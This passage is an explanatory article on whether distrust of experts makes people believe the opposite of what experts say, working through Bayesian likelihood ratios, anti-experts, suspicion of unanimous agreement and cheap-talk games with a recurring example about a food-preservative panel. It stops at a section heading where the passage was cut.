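# Does low trust in experts make people believe the opposite of what experts say?

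## Following, discounting, ignoring and reversing an expert

Most of what people believe about science comes from other people, usually experts or journalists reporting what experts say. Many people also suspect that at least some experts are incompetent, partisan or paid to say what they say. Psychologists, philosophers and political scientists have studied how this suspicion affects belief, including whether it can lead people to believe the opposite of what an expert tells them.

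Suppose Ruth hears a panel of toxicologists announce that a new food preservative is safe, but she thinks the panel favours the manufacturers. She might believe the toxicologists anyway, or believe them only a little. She might ignore them and keep her earlier view. Or she might take their announcement as a sign that the preservative is unsafe, and become more worried than if they had said nothing. Ignoring the panel and reversing its claim can look the same to an onlooker, because if Ruth already had doubts, she will avoid the preservative either way. To tell the two apart, we need to know what she would have believed if the panel had said nothing.

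### Four responses on a probability scale

A person's prior is how probable they think a claim is before hearing the expert. Following an expert means moving from the prior as far as someone who fully trusted the expert would. Discounting means moving in the same direction, but less far. Ignoring means giving the expert's view no weight and staying at the prior. Reversing means treating the expert's statement as evidence for the opposite and moving away from what the expert said.

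How far Ruth should move depends on how often she thinks the toxicologists get such questions right. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the rule for witnesses in the early nineteenth century. Suppose the prior is 50%, *m* witnesses affirm an event, *n* deny it, and each tells the truth with probability *p*. Then, according to *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018), Laplace put the probability of the event at

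$$P = \frac{p^{m-n}}{p^{m-n} + (1-p)^{m-n}}$$

With one witness who affirms and nobody who denies, this reduces to *P* = *p*. If Ruth starts at 50%, her belief ends up equal to the share of cases in which she expects the expert to be right. If she thinks the panel as a whole is right nine times in ten, she ends at 90%. If she thinks it is right six times in ten, she ends at 60%. At five in ten she stays at 50%, and at three in ten she drops to 30%. If someone who fully trusted the panel would think it right nine times in ten, then ending at 60% is discounting, 50% is ignoring and 30% is reversing.

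For other priors, Ruth multiplies her prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the expert's statement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so an expert with a likelihood ratio of 9 brings her to odds of 9 to 4, or 69%.

| How often Ruth thinks the expert is right | Likelihood ratio | Belief from a prior of 50% | Belief from a prior of 20% | Response |
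|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times in 10 | 9 | 90% | 69% | Following |
| 6 times in 10 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% | Discounting |
| 5 times in 10 | 1 | 50% | 20% | Ignoring |
| 3 times in 10 | 0.43 | 30% | 10% | Reversing |

Laplace's formula also covers experts who agree. Five experts who are each right 60% of the time would take Ruth from 50% to 88%, and five who are each right 30% of the time would take her down to about 1%. Experts who are right half the time would leave her at 50%, however many of them agree. These results assume that the experts make their mistakes independently. Agreement among five toxicologists who work for the same employer counts for closer to one expert's opinion than five.

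Theorists disagree about whether a distrusted source can count as less accurate than chance. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two models. In the model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, an unreliable source's reports have no connection to the truth, so a distrustful listener can at most ignore them. In Olsson and Angere's model, reliability can fall to zero, and a listener who thinks a source is that unreliable takes its report as evidence of the opposite. Collins and colleagues call this property "anti-reliability" and give the example of a used-car dealer who recommends one vehicle over another.

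O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, built a model in which the same person can move from one of these responses to the next as trust falls. Ian tells Jill that he observed some piece of evidence, and Jill trusts him less the further his beliefs are from hers. If *d* is the distance between their beliefs, *m* is how fast trust drops with distance, and *q* is how likely Jill thought the evidence was before Ian spoke, her confidence in the evidence afterwards is 1 − *d* × *m* × (1 − *q*), with a floor at zero. If *q* is 75% and *m* is 2, Jill takes Ian's report as certain when they agree completely. At a distance of 0.25 her confidence is 87.5%, which is discounting. At 0.5 it is 75%, the same as before he spoke. At 0.75 it is 62.5%, so his report has made her think the evidence less likely, which O'Connor and Weatherall call "anti-updating". They argue that judging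 colleagues by how much they agree with you is defensible and common, but do not claim that it is rational.

### Disagreeing with experts is not the same as reversing them

As the table shows, people can reject a scientific finding even after experts have moved them towards it, so a poll in which a third of the public rejects a finding does not show that a third has reversed the scientists. If Ruth starts out 20% confident that the preservative is safe and thinks the panel is right six times in ten, she finishes at 27%. She still thinks the preservative is probably unsafe, although the toxicologists moved her towards their view. People can also reverse the experts and still agree with them. If Ruth starts at 90% and thinks the panel is right only three times in ten, she drops to 79%, so she has moved away from the panel's view but still thinks the preservative is probably safe.

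Ignoring other people's evidence is enough to keep a disagreement going indefinitely. O'Connor and Weatherall simulated scientists who shared all their data but gave no weight to data from colleagues whose beliefs were too far from their own. The simulated scientists never treated a colleague's data as support for the opposite view. Across all the settings they tried, 50% of runs ended with the community permanently split, 40% with everyone right and 10% with everyone wrong. O'Connor and Weatherall warn that these shares depend on the settings, but the splits kept appearing. Their real-world example is the long dispute among doctors over chronic Lyme disease, in which each side has access to the other's evidence and appears to discount it.

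A person may also reject one expert because they believe another. *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 2026) reports a survey of 1,650 US adults, who had markedly more confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders. On specific topics, they had more confidence in the major professional associations than in the agencies. A respondent who disbelieves an agency head may therefore be following a professional association, such as the paediatricians' one.

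### What a study has to measure

To tell ignoring an expert from reversing one, a researcher has to know what people would have believed without the expert. The researcher can measure people's beliefs before the message or use a comparable group that never sees it.

Collins and colleagues asked participants to rate how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then to rate it again after learning who had said it. One claim was that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Some participants were told that the speaker was a clinical nurse specialist, and others that it was a drug addict. In the first experiment, with 99 people recruited mostly through Lund University, reliable speakers raised ratings by 1.84 points and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. In a repeat with 79 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the rise was 2.23 and the fall was 1.73.

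Collins and colleagues read the falls in ratings as anti-reliability, meaning that people took the speaker's word as evidence against the claim. But people first rated the claim as a bare sentence in a questionnaire, and they may well have assumed that it came from someone with some reason to say it. On learning that it came from an addict, they would drop that assumption and lower their rating, even if nobody took the addict's word as evidence against the claim. The design has no baseline rating from people who were asked about cough remedies without seeing anyone assert anything.

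A before-measure has another weakness, because people change their minds between surveys for reasons unrelated to the message. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, therefore used both a before-measure and a control group. In one of their experiments, about 2,100 Americans gave their views on gun control in a first survey. In a second survey, the researchers randomly assigned them to see evidence in favour of gun control, evidence against it, or no evidence. The first survey identified who initially opposed gun control, and the group that saw no evidence served as the comparison.

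Even this design cannot show how a message changed one person's view, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message. It gives only averages, which can hide people who moved the other way. If eighty people in a hundred move ten points towards an expert and twenty move ten points away, the group's average moves six points towards the expert. Guess and Coppock accept that an average shift away from the message proves that some people moved away, but that an average shift towards it does not rule out a minority moving away.

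Changing what the expert says also helps distinguish ignoring from reversing, because a reverser pays as much attention to the expert as a follower does. Similarly, according to *Conformity in numbers*, people who conform to a group and people who deliberately do the opposite both pay attention to others. If Ruth ignores the panel, her belief that the preservative is safe ends at 50% whether the panel calls it safe or dangerous. If she reverses a panel that she thinks is right three times in ten, her belief ends at 30% when the panel says "safe" and at 70% when it says "dangerous". The experiments in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) allow this comparison because the same kind of source told some participants that a government policy was beneficial and told others that it was harmful.

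Researchers also need to measure trust before the message. In a companion experiment with 131 people, Collins and colleagues found that hearing a source make an unexpected claim lowered the source's reliability rating by 1.12 points out of 10, while an expected claim raised it by 0.45. The repeat on Mechanical Turk confirmed the rise but left the fall uncertain. Still, researchers who measure trust only afterwards may find that people who reject a claim distrust its source, without being able to tell whether the distrust or the rejection came first.

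### Weight of advice

Laboratory researchers often work with quantities instead of probabilities. A participant guesses the distance between two cities, sees an adviser's guess, and may then revise. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that the participant moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

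If Ruth first guesses 400 km and the adviser says 600 km, a final answer of 460 km gives a weight of 60/200, or 0.3. The weight is 0 if she stays at 400 km, 1 if she adopts 600 km and −0.25 if she moves to 350 km. A negative weight means she moved away from the advice. This is the closest these tasks come to reversing, though a question with many possible answers has no single opposite.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. Participants moved 48% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested high-quality advice, 37% towards neutrally described ones and 32% towards those who sounded poor. Averaging two independent, well-meant guesses usually beats relying on one, so moving halfway would be a sensible rule. People on average move less than that, a habit psychologists call egocentric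 discounting. Participants on average still moved towards the poor-sounding advisers, discounting them only mildly more than the neutrally described ones.

These averages are a poor way to find reversers, though. Some researchers compute the weight from absolute values, which turns Ruth's retreat to 350 km into +0.25, the same score as an advance to 450 km. Researchers usually discard answers like hers. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, the final answer fell between the first estimate and the advice in 97% of 792 cases, and the researchers removed the rest. So at most 3% of the answers in that experiment moved away from the advice, and the advice there was the correct answer. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, on how patients with schizophrenia take advice, also treats answers that moved further from the advice as exceptions to the measure.

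An average weight can also hide differences between people. The typical result is about 0.3, but *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites a warning from the researchers Soll and Larrick that this may come from a mixture of strategies. If seven people ignore the adviser and three adopt the advice outright, the average is 0.3 even though nobody moved 30% of the way. Similarly, an average near zero may mean that everyone ignored the adviser, or that followers and reversers cancelled each other out.

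### Low-trust environments and the grounds for distrust

In a low-trust environment, many people doubt the competence, honesty or motives of those who speak as experts. Whole countries seldom fit this description when the experts are scientists. In January 2026 Pew Research Center reported that 77% of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, including 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans. In Germany, Wissenschaft im Dialog's *Science Barometer 2025* (2025) found that 54% had high trust in science and research and one in ten had little or none. A survey study, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), found no widespread lack of trust. Even a small distrustful minority might affect how policymakers use evidence, according to the study. Low trust is more often limited to particular populations, subjects or institutions.

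People distrust experts for different reasons, which imply different likelihood ratios. An expert may lack skill, the ability to find out the truth. In Young and de-Wit's model, a person with no expertise and no bias testifies at random, which is the coin-flip case. An expert may also have a bias, a tendency to take one position whatever the evidence shows. Young and de-Wit stress that bias need not be dishonest, since it can come from the information a person relies on or from the way they reason. Suppose Ruth thinks the panel would call a safe preservative safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one safe 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the announcement raises her belief that the preservative is safe from 50% to 54%. If she thinks the panel would say "safe" no matter what, the announcement doesn't change her belief. Finally, an expert may intend to deceive. In several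 of these models, a liar says the opposite of what they believe. Of the three reasons, only deception pushes a skilled expert's likelihood ratio below 1, where reversing makes sense.

Survey questions about trust do not fit this scheme very well. The Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, a 14-item questionnaire introduced in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, scores expertise, integrity and benevolence separately. German surveys described in *An anchor in troubled times* offered respondents one reason for distrust under each heading: that scientists often make mistakes (expertise), that they adjust results to their own expectations (integrity), and that they depend heavily on their funders (benevolence). A respondent could agree with all three and still have no reason to think that scientists are wrong more often than right. Such answers show that a person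 has grounds to discount or ignore scientists, but they cannot show that the person reverses what scientists say.

### Backlash and reactance

Backlash is a measured result in which a group that sees a message ends up further from it than a comparable group that did not see it. Backlash can have any cause, whereas reversing is an inference that a person draws from who is speaking. A group can include reversers without showing backlash, because the result is an average. Backlash can also occur without any reversers, for instance when a message annoys people or reminds them of arguments for the other side. Guess and Coppock found no backlash in any of their three experiments, and the corrections in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* do not change that result. However, their messages were evidence and arguments, and they did not design the experiments to vary how much people trusted an expert.

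Reactance is resistance to a message because it feels like pressure or a threat to one's freedom to choose. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (2015) reviews the later work. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* distinguishes threatened freedom from two other motives for resisting, reluctance to change and concern about deception. Only concern about deception is about whether the speaker is telling the truth. Ruth could think the toxicologists are right nine times in ten and still resent them for telling her she had no excuse for avoiding the preservative. She might then refuse it, or answer a survey more angrily, without changing her estimate of its safety.

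Tone can produce backlash by itself. In the *Confronting Core Issues* experiments, the language model GPT-3 wrote arguments against each participant's deeply held positions, and attitudes hardened only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. To show that backlash comes from reversing an expert, a researcher therefore has to keep the wording fixed and change only the speaker.

Some people move away from an expert's view in order to be seen doing so. *Conformity in numbers* lists motives for doing the opposite of others, including a wish to stand apart from people one dislikes and a wish to display one's independence. These people's answers depend on what the expert says, just as the answers of people who believe the opposite do, so changing the expert's claim from "safe" to "dangerous" would not distinguish the two groups. Paying participants for correct answers might, because it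 gives people who are only making a point a reason to report what they really think.

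## When it is rational to believe the opposite of what an expert says

Multiplying prior odds by a likelihood ratio, as Ruth did earlier, is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The same rule settles when she should reverse the toxicologists. Written out for a panel that has called the preservative safe, it is:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{panel says safe})}{P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{panel says safe})} = \frac{P(\text{panel says safe}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{panel says safe}\mid\text{dangerous})}\times\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{dangerous})}$$

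Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) point out in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that the likelihood ratio, here the fraction after the equals sign, determines which way a belief moves. Ruth's prior affects how far her belief moves but not the direction. So reversing is rational only when the ratio is below 1, that is, when the panel is more likely to say "safe" about a dangerous preservative than about a safe one.

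A panel can be wrong more often than right without meeting this condition. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 food additives are dangerous, and an overcautious panel warns against 95 of those and 540 of the 900 safe ones. It is wrong about 545 of the 1,000. But it warns against 95% of dangerous additives and only 60% of safe ones, so a warning is about 1.6 times as likely for a dangerous additive as for a safe one. A warning should therefore raise Ruth's belief that an additive is dangerous from 10% to about 15%.

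### Why bias alone is not enough

If a panel would call any preservative safe, its saying so has a likelihood ratio of 1. "They would say that anyway" is then a good reason for Ruth to stay at her prior, but not to think the preservative is more likely to be dangerous.

Now suppose the panel always calls a safe preservative safe, and calls a dangerous one safe 80% of the time. The ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25, so hearing "safe" should raise Ruth's probability that the preservative is safe from 50% to 56%. If she hears "dangerous", she can be certain that it is dangerous, because this panel never says that about a safe preservative. Starting from 50%, she should expect to hear "safe" nine times in ten, so a panel with this bias will usually change her belief only slightly.

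The same holds for any amount of this kind of bias. Let *b* be the share of cases in which the panel says "safe" without looking at the evidence. In the remaining cases it says "safe" with probability *h* if the preservative is safe and *f* if it is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{b + (1-b)\,h}{b + (1-b)\,f}$$

As long as the panel has some skill, *h* is larger than *f*, so the ratio is above 1. More bias moves the ratio closer to 1 but never below it. In the previous paragraph's example, *b* is 80% and the panel is otherwise perfect.

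But bias can make a lukewarm endorsement lower Ruth's belief that a preservative is safe. Jern, Chang and Kemp's *Bayesian Belief Polarization* gives the example of a recommendation letter that is positive but not enthusiastic, which an experienced reader takes as a sign of misgivings. Suppose an industry-friendly panel says "safe" about 90% of safe preservatives and 50% of dangerous ones, "safe in small amounts" about 10% and 40%, and "dangerous" about none of the safe ones and 10% of the dangerous ones. The middle verdict is four times as likely for a dangerous preservative as for a safe one, so it should take Ruth from 50% down to 20%. She is still treating the panel as informative, since a plain "safe" would have raised her belief. But a researcher who recorded only that experts had endorsed the preservative would count her as believing the opposite of what they said.

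### How many deceivers it takes

Deception is different, because a skilled liar's statements point away from the truth. Suppose Ruth hears one toxicologist and does not know which kind she is listening to. Honest toxicologists are right 90% of the time. Deceivers know just as much but state the opposite of what they believe, so what they say is right 10% of the time. If *d* is the share of deceivers, the chance that a randomly chosen toxicologist is right is

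$$0.9\,(1-d) + 0.1\,d = 0.9 - 0.8\,d$$

which falls below 50% only if *d* is more than half.

| Share of deceivers | Chance that the expert is right | Likelihood ratio | Rational response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9 | Following |
| 10% | 82% | 4.6 | Discounting |
| 25% | 70% | 2.3 | Discounting |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | Ignoring |
| 60% | 42% | 0.72 | Reversing |
| 75% | 30% | 0.43 | Reversing |

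It is rational to believe the opposite of what a randomly chosen toxicologist says only if you think liars outnumber honest toxicologists. Suppose toxicologists' beliefs are right 90% of the time and liars say the opposite of what they believe. Someone who thinks a quarter of toxicologists are liars and the rest are honest has a very cynical view of the profession, but hearing one toxicologist make a claim should still raise their confidence in it from 50% to 70%. Adding toxicologists who merely guess does not change the direction in which they should move. If 30% are honest, 10% lie and 60% guess, a random toxicologist is right 58% of the time.

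The threshold is one half only because both groups are equally skilled. If honest experts are right with probability *a* and deceivers manage to state a falsehood with probability *c*, reversing is rational when

$$d > \frac{a - \tfrac{1}{2}}{a + c - 1}$$

If honest experts are right 60% of the time and deceivers mislead 90% of the time, it is rational for Ruth to believe the opposite of what an expert says when more than a fifth of experts are deceivers. This would require the deceivers to know far more than their honest colleagues, as they might in a cover-up. If honest experts are right 90% of the time and deceivers mislead 60% of the time, more than four fifths of experts would have to be deceivers. Both calculations assume that deceivers say the opposite of what they believe, but a liar who expects Ruth to reverse their claims could mislead her by telling the truth.

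### Anti-experts

Philosophers call a source an anti-expert if it is wrong more often than chance, whether or not it means to deceive. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) argue that learning that a faculty such as judgement or eyesight is unreliable calls for a very different response from learning that it is anti-reliable. An unreliable faculty doesn't track the truth particularly well, while an anti-reliable one tends to get things wrong.

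Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes the ordinary range of advisers. You defer completely to experts, so if a trusted forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, you do too. You should ignore "fakes and fools", and most advisers fall between these extremes. An anti-expert is worse than the fakes and fools, because you should believe the opposite of what she says instead of ignoring her. If a forecaster's probabilities were always exactly reversed, you should put the chance of rain at 40% when she says 60%.

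It can be reasonable to regard someone else as an anti-expert, a person whose beliefs about a subject are highly inaccurate. *Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen, 2007) retells Egan and Elga's story of Professor X, a geologist who checks Professor Z's track record and rationally concludes that Z is an anti-expert about geology. X then discovers that she is Z. According to Egan and Elga, she cannot rationally keep both her geological opinions and her low assessment of them, so she should change the opinions until she is no longer an anti-expert. *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito, 2010) replies that real people, unlike ideal reasoners, are sometimes more rational for seeing themselves as anti-experts. This dispute is only about one's own beliefs, so someone with evidence like X's could still rationally treat another person as an anti-expert.

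A short record of mostly wrong verdicts is weak evidence that a panel is an anti-expert, meaning that it is wrong more often than right. Suppose Ruth finds that the panel got seven of its last ten verdicts wrong, in cases where safe and dangerous preservatives were equally common. A panel that is wrong 70% of the time would produce this record 27% of the time, and a panel that guesses would produce it 12% of the time. The record is therefore only about 2.3 times as likely to come from the anti-expert as from the guesser. If Ruth thought beforehand that guessing panels were ten times as common as anti-expert ones, she should still think that the panel is probably guessing.

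Guessing is also the more likely explanation in general. To be wrong 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a source has to give answers that depend on the truth somehow, like a person who reads a gauge upside down. People with false beliefs have often formed them without much regard to the evidence, which makes them unreliable. According to *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company* (2023), the best policy is usually to ignore them. The same paper points out that an anti-expert is much less useful when a question has many possible answers. If someone who is always wrong about dice predicts a three, the chance of each other number rises only from one in six to one in five.

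### How two rational people can move apart

If Alice and Bob hear the same expert and use the same likelihood ratio, they must move in the same direction, however far apart they start. The common view that it is irrational for two people to move apart on the same evidence is therefore correct in this simple case. Jern, Chang and Kemp show that two people can rationally move apart when they disagree about another fact that affects what the evidence means. In their example, Alice and Bob see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so Alice becomes more confident that Smith is the stronger player and Bob becomes more confident that Jones is.

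The further fact can be how good a source is. In another example from Jern and colleagues, Carol wants a promotion, and her CV mentions that she appears in *The Directory of Notable People*. Alice thinks the Directory is reputable and Bob thinks it is not. If it is reputable, a qualified person has a 90% chance of appearing in it and an unqualified person 10%. If it is disreputable, the chances are 10% and 50%, because mainly unqualified people would pad a CV with such a listing. If each is certain about the Directory, the likelihood ratio is 9 for Alice and 0.2 for Bob, so Alice's confidence that Carol is qualified rises from 60% to 93%, and Bob's falls from 40% to 12%.

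Bob's reversal is rational even though nobody has lied. His ratio would be 1 if the Directory listed people at random, but it is below 1 because of who seeks the endorsement. Ruth could reason the same way if she thought that makers of safe preservatives rarely used this panel, while makers of dangerous ones went to it because it approves everything. She would learn nothing from the verdict itself, but the maker's choice of panel would be evidence that the preservative is dangerous. This reasoning only works if she has some reason to think that makers of dangerous preservatives seek out the panel more often than makers of safe ones.

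However, people's views can move further apart without anyone treating unwelcome evidence as support for their own side. In the best-known experiment on the subject, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty one study suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of their original view. Jern and colleagues offer a model in which researchers tend to find what they already believe, and each participant thinks that most experts are on the other side. In their model, Alice starts out 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime. Reading both studies raises her confidence to 88%, because she can attribute the unwelcome one to the researchers' bias. Reading only the unwelcome study would lower it to 67%, so she discounts that study but never treats it as evidence for her own side. Jern and colleagues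 say only that this explanation is possible, since nobody knows what the participants in 1979 assumed.

Beliefs can also move apart without finely tuned assumptions. Jern and colleagues drew random probabilities for the three simplest structures in which a further fact affects the evidence, and the two simulated reasoners moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials. They also asked 417 people to judge which of two classes of invented disease a patient had, then showed them two contradictory test results. Some saw results that should have made them more certain of their first diagnosis, and others saw results that should have left their certainty unchanged. When the researchers reminded participants that both tests could not be accurate, 43% of the first group became more certain, against 22% of the second. Without the reminder, the most common response in the first group was to become less certain.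 Some people evidently reason in the way the model requires, but many do not, and because the diseases were invented, participants had no motive to distrust anyone. The psychologists John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky later fitted a similar model to people's reactions to climate scientists' agreement.

### Mixing a source's stated reliability with an alternative

Ruth has usually heard how accurate the panel is supposed to be, and the question is how far she believes it. The economists Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, give a model of this. Let *σ* be the stated reliability of the source, meaning how often it is supposed to make each statement when the claim is true and when it is false. Let *ρ* be the listener's own alternative theory of how the statements come about, and *τ* the listener's trust in the stated version, from 0 to 1. The listener then applies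 Bayes' rule as if the reliability were

$$\tau\sigma + (1-\tau)\rho$$

Noor and Yang derive this formula from all but one of the properties that a perfectly trusting Bayesian's beliefs would have. They drop the property that only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, however rare the statement is. They then prove that anyone whose beliefs keep the other properties must behave as if using such a mixture.

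The effect of low trust depends on what the person thinks is true if the expert is not reliable. Suppose the panel claims to be right 90% of the time, both when a preservative is safe and when it is dangerous. The panel says a preservative is safe, and Ruth's prior probability that it is safe is 50%.

| Ruth's trust in the stated accuracy | Otherwise the panel guesses | Otherwise it always says "safe" | Otherwise it says the opposite of the truth 90% of the time |
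|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 72% | 66% |
| 40% | 66% | 60% | 42% |
| 10% | 54% | 52% | 18% |

In the second and third columns, her belief falls towards 50% as her trust falls, but stays above 50% as long as she has any trust. Noor and Yang prove more generally that if the alternative is uninformative, the listener moves less than a trusting Bayesian would, but never in the opposite direction. The third column is a version of their example of a strategic speaker, who claims to report honestly but always sends the message that suits the speaker.

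Reversing appears only in the last column, and only at low trust. For a yes-or-no claim the condition is

$$(1-\tau)\,\big[\rho(\text{says safe}\mid\text{dangerous}) - \rho(\text{says safe}\mid\text{safe})\big] > \tau\,\big[\sigma(\text{says safe}\mid\text{safe}) - \sigma(\text{says safe}\mid\text{dangerous})\big]$$

So Ruth should reverse only if she thinks the panel may say "safe" more often when a preservative is dangerous than when it is safe, and gives that possibility enough weight to outweigh her trust in the panel's stated accuracy. If the alternative to the stated accuracy is a panel that calls 90% of dangerous preservatives and 10% of safe ones "safe", she should reverse once her trust drops below 50%. If the alternative is a panel that calls 60% of dangerous preservatives and 40% of safe ones "safe", her trust has to be below 20%.

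The model also lets trust change with what the source says. Trust rises if the statement was more likely on the stated account than on the alternative, and falls if it was less likely. If Ruth starts with 40% trust and suspects that the panel otherwise always says "safe", hearing "safe" cuts her trust to 25%, while hearing "dangerous" raises it to 100%. Noor and Yang give the example of a text message from a sibling asking for money. The request looks genuine if the sibling often texts, but if the sibling normally phones, you may suspect a scammer and refuse. Similarly, Elga argues that if a forecaster announces that it will rain eggplants, you should doubt the forecaster instead of expecting eggplants. An implausible claim from an expert can therefore carry almost no weight without being evidence for the opposite.

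One weakness of the model as an explanation of reversals is that nobody observes the alternative, so a researcher who sees someone believe the opposite of what an expert says can always credit that person with a suitable theory of deception. Noor and Yang limit this freedom by requiring the same alternative and the same level of trust for everything that a given source might claim about its accuracy. For instance, if Ruth has 40% trust and the alternative in the last column, she must also become more confident that the preservative is safe when the panel calls it dangerous. Noor and Yang note that this "backfire effect" can occur, but exclude it from most of their later results.

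### When experts agree too much

Near-unanimous agreement can be a reason for suspicion. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 75% chance that five toxicologists are all honest and right nine times in ten, and a 25% chance that they are all deceivers and wrong nine times in ten. If all five agree on a claim, her confidence in it rises from 50% to only 75%, and agreement among fifty such toxicologists would raise it no further.

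Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show that belief can even fall as agreement grows. In their police line-up example, they use an earlier experiment to assume that a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% of the time if he is innocent. They add a 1% chance that the police have run the line-up badly, so that 90% of witnesses will pick the suspect whether or not he did it. If the chance of guilt is 50% at the start, it rises to 94% when three witnesses all pick him. When ten witnesses all pick him, it is only 59%, because ten out of ten would be very unusual in a fair line-up, even with a guilty suspect. Gunn and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges condemned him. With their figures and a 1% chance of biased proceedings,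 the chance of guilt is 99% after 20 votes to condemn, 79% after 22 and 59% after all 23.

The same calculation works for a profession. Suppose 100 toxicologists vote on the preservative. Normally each decides independently and is right 90% of the time. But there is a 1% chance that they have colluded, in which case each says "safe" with 99% probability whatever the truth. If Ruth starts at 50%, her belief that the preservative is safe should be as follows:

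| Toxicologists who say "safe" | Ruth's belief that it is safe |
|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 95 of 100 | 99.9% |
| 97 of 100 | 91% |
| 98 of 100 | 65% |
| 99 of 100 | 52% |
| 100 of 100 | 50.2% |

The toxicologists lose nearly all their influence on Ruth when their agreement rises from 90% to 99%. But her belief that the preservative is safe never falls below 50%, where it would have been without them. Colluders would say "safe" equally often about a dangerous preservative and a safe one, so learning that they colluded only returns her to her prior. If she had started at 20%, a 99% vote would leave her at 21%. Researchers who compared only people who heard "90%" with people who heard "99%" might therefore find less belief in the second group and mistake it for reversing. Orchinik and colleagues have run an experiment on different levels of agreement among climate scientists.

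The more agreement Ruth expects from honest experts, the less suspicious she should find 99% agreement. The table assumes that one honest toxicologist in ten gets the answer wrong. If the question is easy and honest toxicologists are right 99% of the time, she should expect 99 votes out of 100, and her belief should be 99%. The independence assumption matters too, because honest experts read the same studies and talk to one another, which makes near-unanimity more likely without collusion.

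Suspicion of unanimous experts justifies believing the opposite of what they say only when collusion is more likely if their claim is false. Gunn and colleagues give the example of a Roman pot that may come from Britain or Italy. Repeated laboratory tests all point to Britain, until contamination becomes the likeliest explanation. If half of contaminated pots are British, belief in a British origin returns to 50%, but if 80% are, it settles at 80%. In the case of the toxicologists, suppose that the chance of collusion is still 1% overall, but that four fifths of collusion concerns dangerous preservatives, because nobody needs to collude to have a safe one declared safe. Ruth should still be almost certain that the preservative is safe if 90 of the 100 toxicologists say so, but if 99 say so, her belief should drop to 23%.

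## Why a deliberate liar is hard to reverse

Ruth can safely reverse the readings of a pressure gauge that is wired backwards, because it will keep reading low when the pressure is high, whatever she does with them. The same goes for a computer adviser with a fixed error rate. But if a person who wants to mislead Ruth notices that she believes the opposite of everything he says, he can mislead her by telling the truth.

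### A game with opposed interests

Suppose there is £10 in one of two boxes, and each box is equally likely to hold it. Victor knows which box it is and names one of them to Ruth. If Ruth opens the right box she keeps the money, and otherwise Victor does. Economists call messages like Victor's cheap talk, because they cost nothing to send and Ruth cannot check them. If Victor names the right box with probability *t*, and Ruth opens the box he names with probability *r*, her chance of winning is

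$$t\,r + (1-t)(1-r) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(t-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(r-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If Victor lies 80% of the time, Ruth does best to reverse him every time, and she wins 80% of the time. Once Victor notices, he does best to tell the truth every time, and she never wins. She should then start following him, which gives him a reason to lie again. Game theorists call a situation an equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Here that happens only when *t* and *r* are both one half. Victor's words then carry no information, and Ruth wins half the time, as she would have if he had said nothing. She can also guarantee the same chance of winning by ignoring him and tossing a coin.

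In game theory, a "babbling" equilibrium is one in which messages have no connection to the truth and listeners ignore them. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoff as babbling. According to the same notes, this result does not extend to cases where the two sides rank the outcomes in opposite orders but one side's gain does not equal the other's loss.

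The same reasoning changes the earlier result about toxicologists. Suppose again that honest ones are right 90% of the time and that deceivers know just as much. This time the deceivers want Ruth to be wrong and know how she responds to what toxicologists say. If most toxicologists are honest, she believes what she is told, and the deceivers always lie. If most are deceivers and they always lie, she believes the opposite, so they have to tell the truth often enough to stop her from doing that. When the share of deceivers, *d*, is above one half, they lie with probability 1/(2*d*).

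| Share of deceivers | Chance that the expert is right if deceivers always lie | Chance that the expert is right if deceivers adapt | How often adapting deceivers lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70% | 70% | Always |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Always |
| 60% | 42% | 50% | 83% |
| 75% | 30% | 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

If deceivers adapt, it is never rational for Ruth to believe the opposite of what a toxicologist says, even if she thinks all toxicologists are deceivers. At most, she should ignore them.

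### When interests partly overlap

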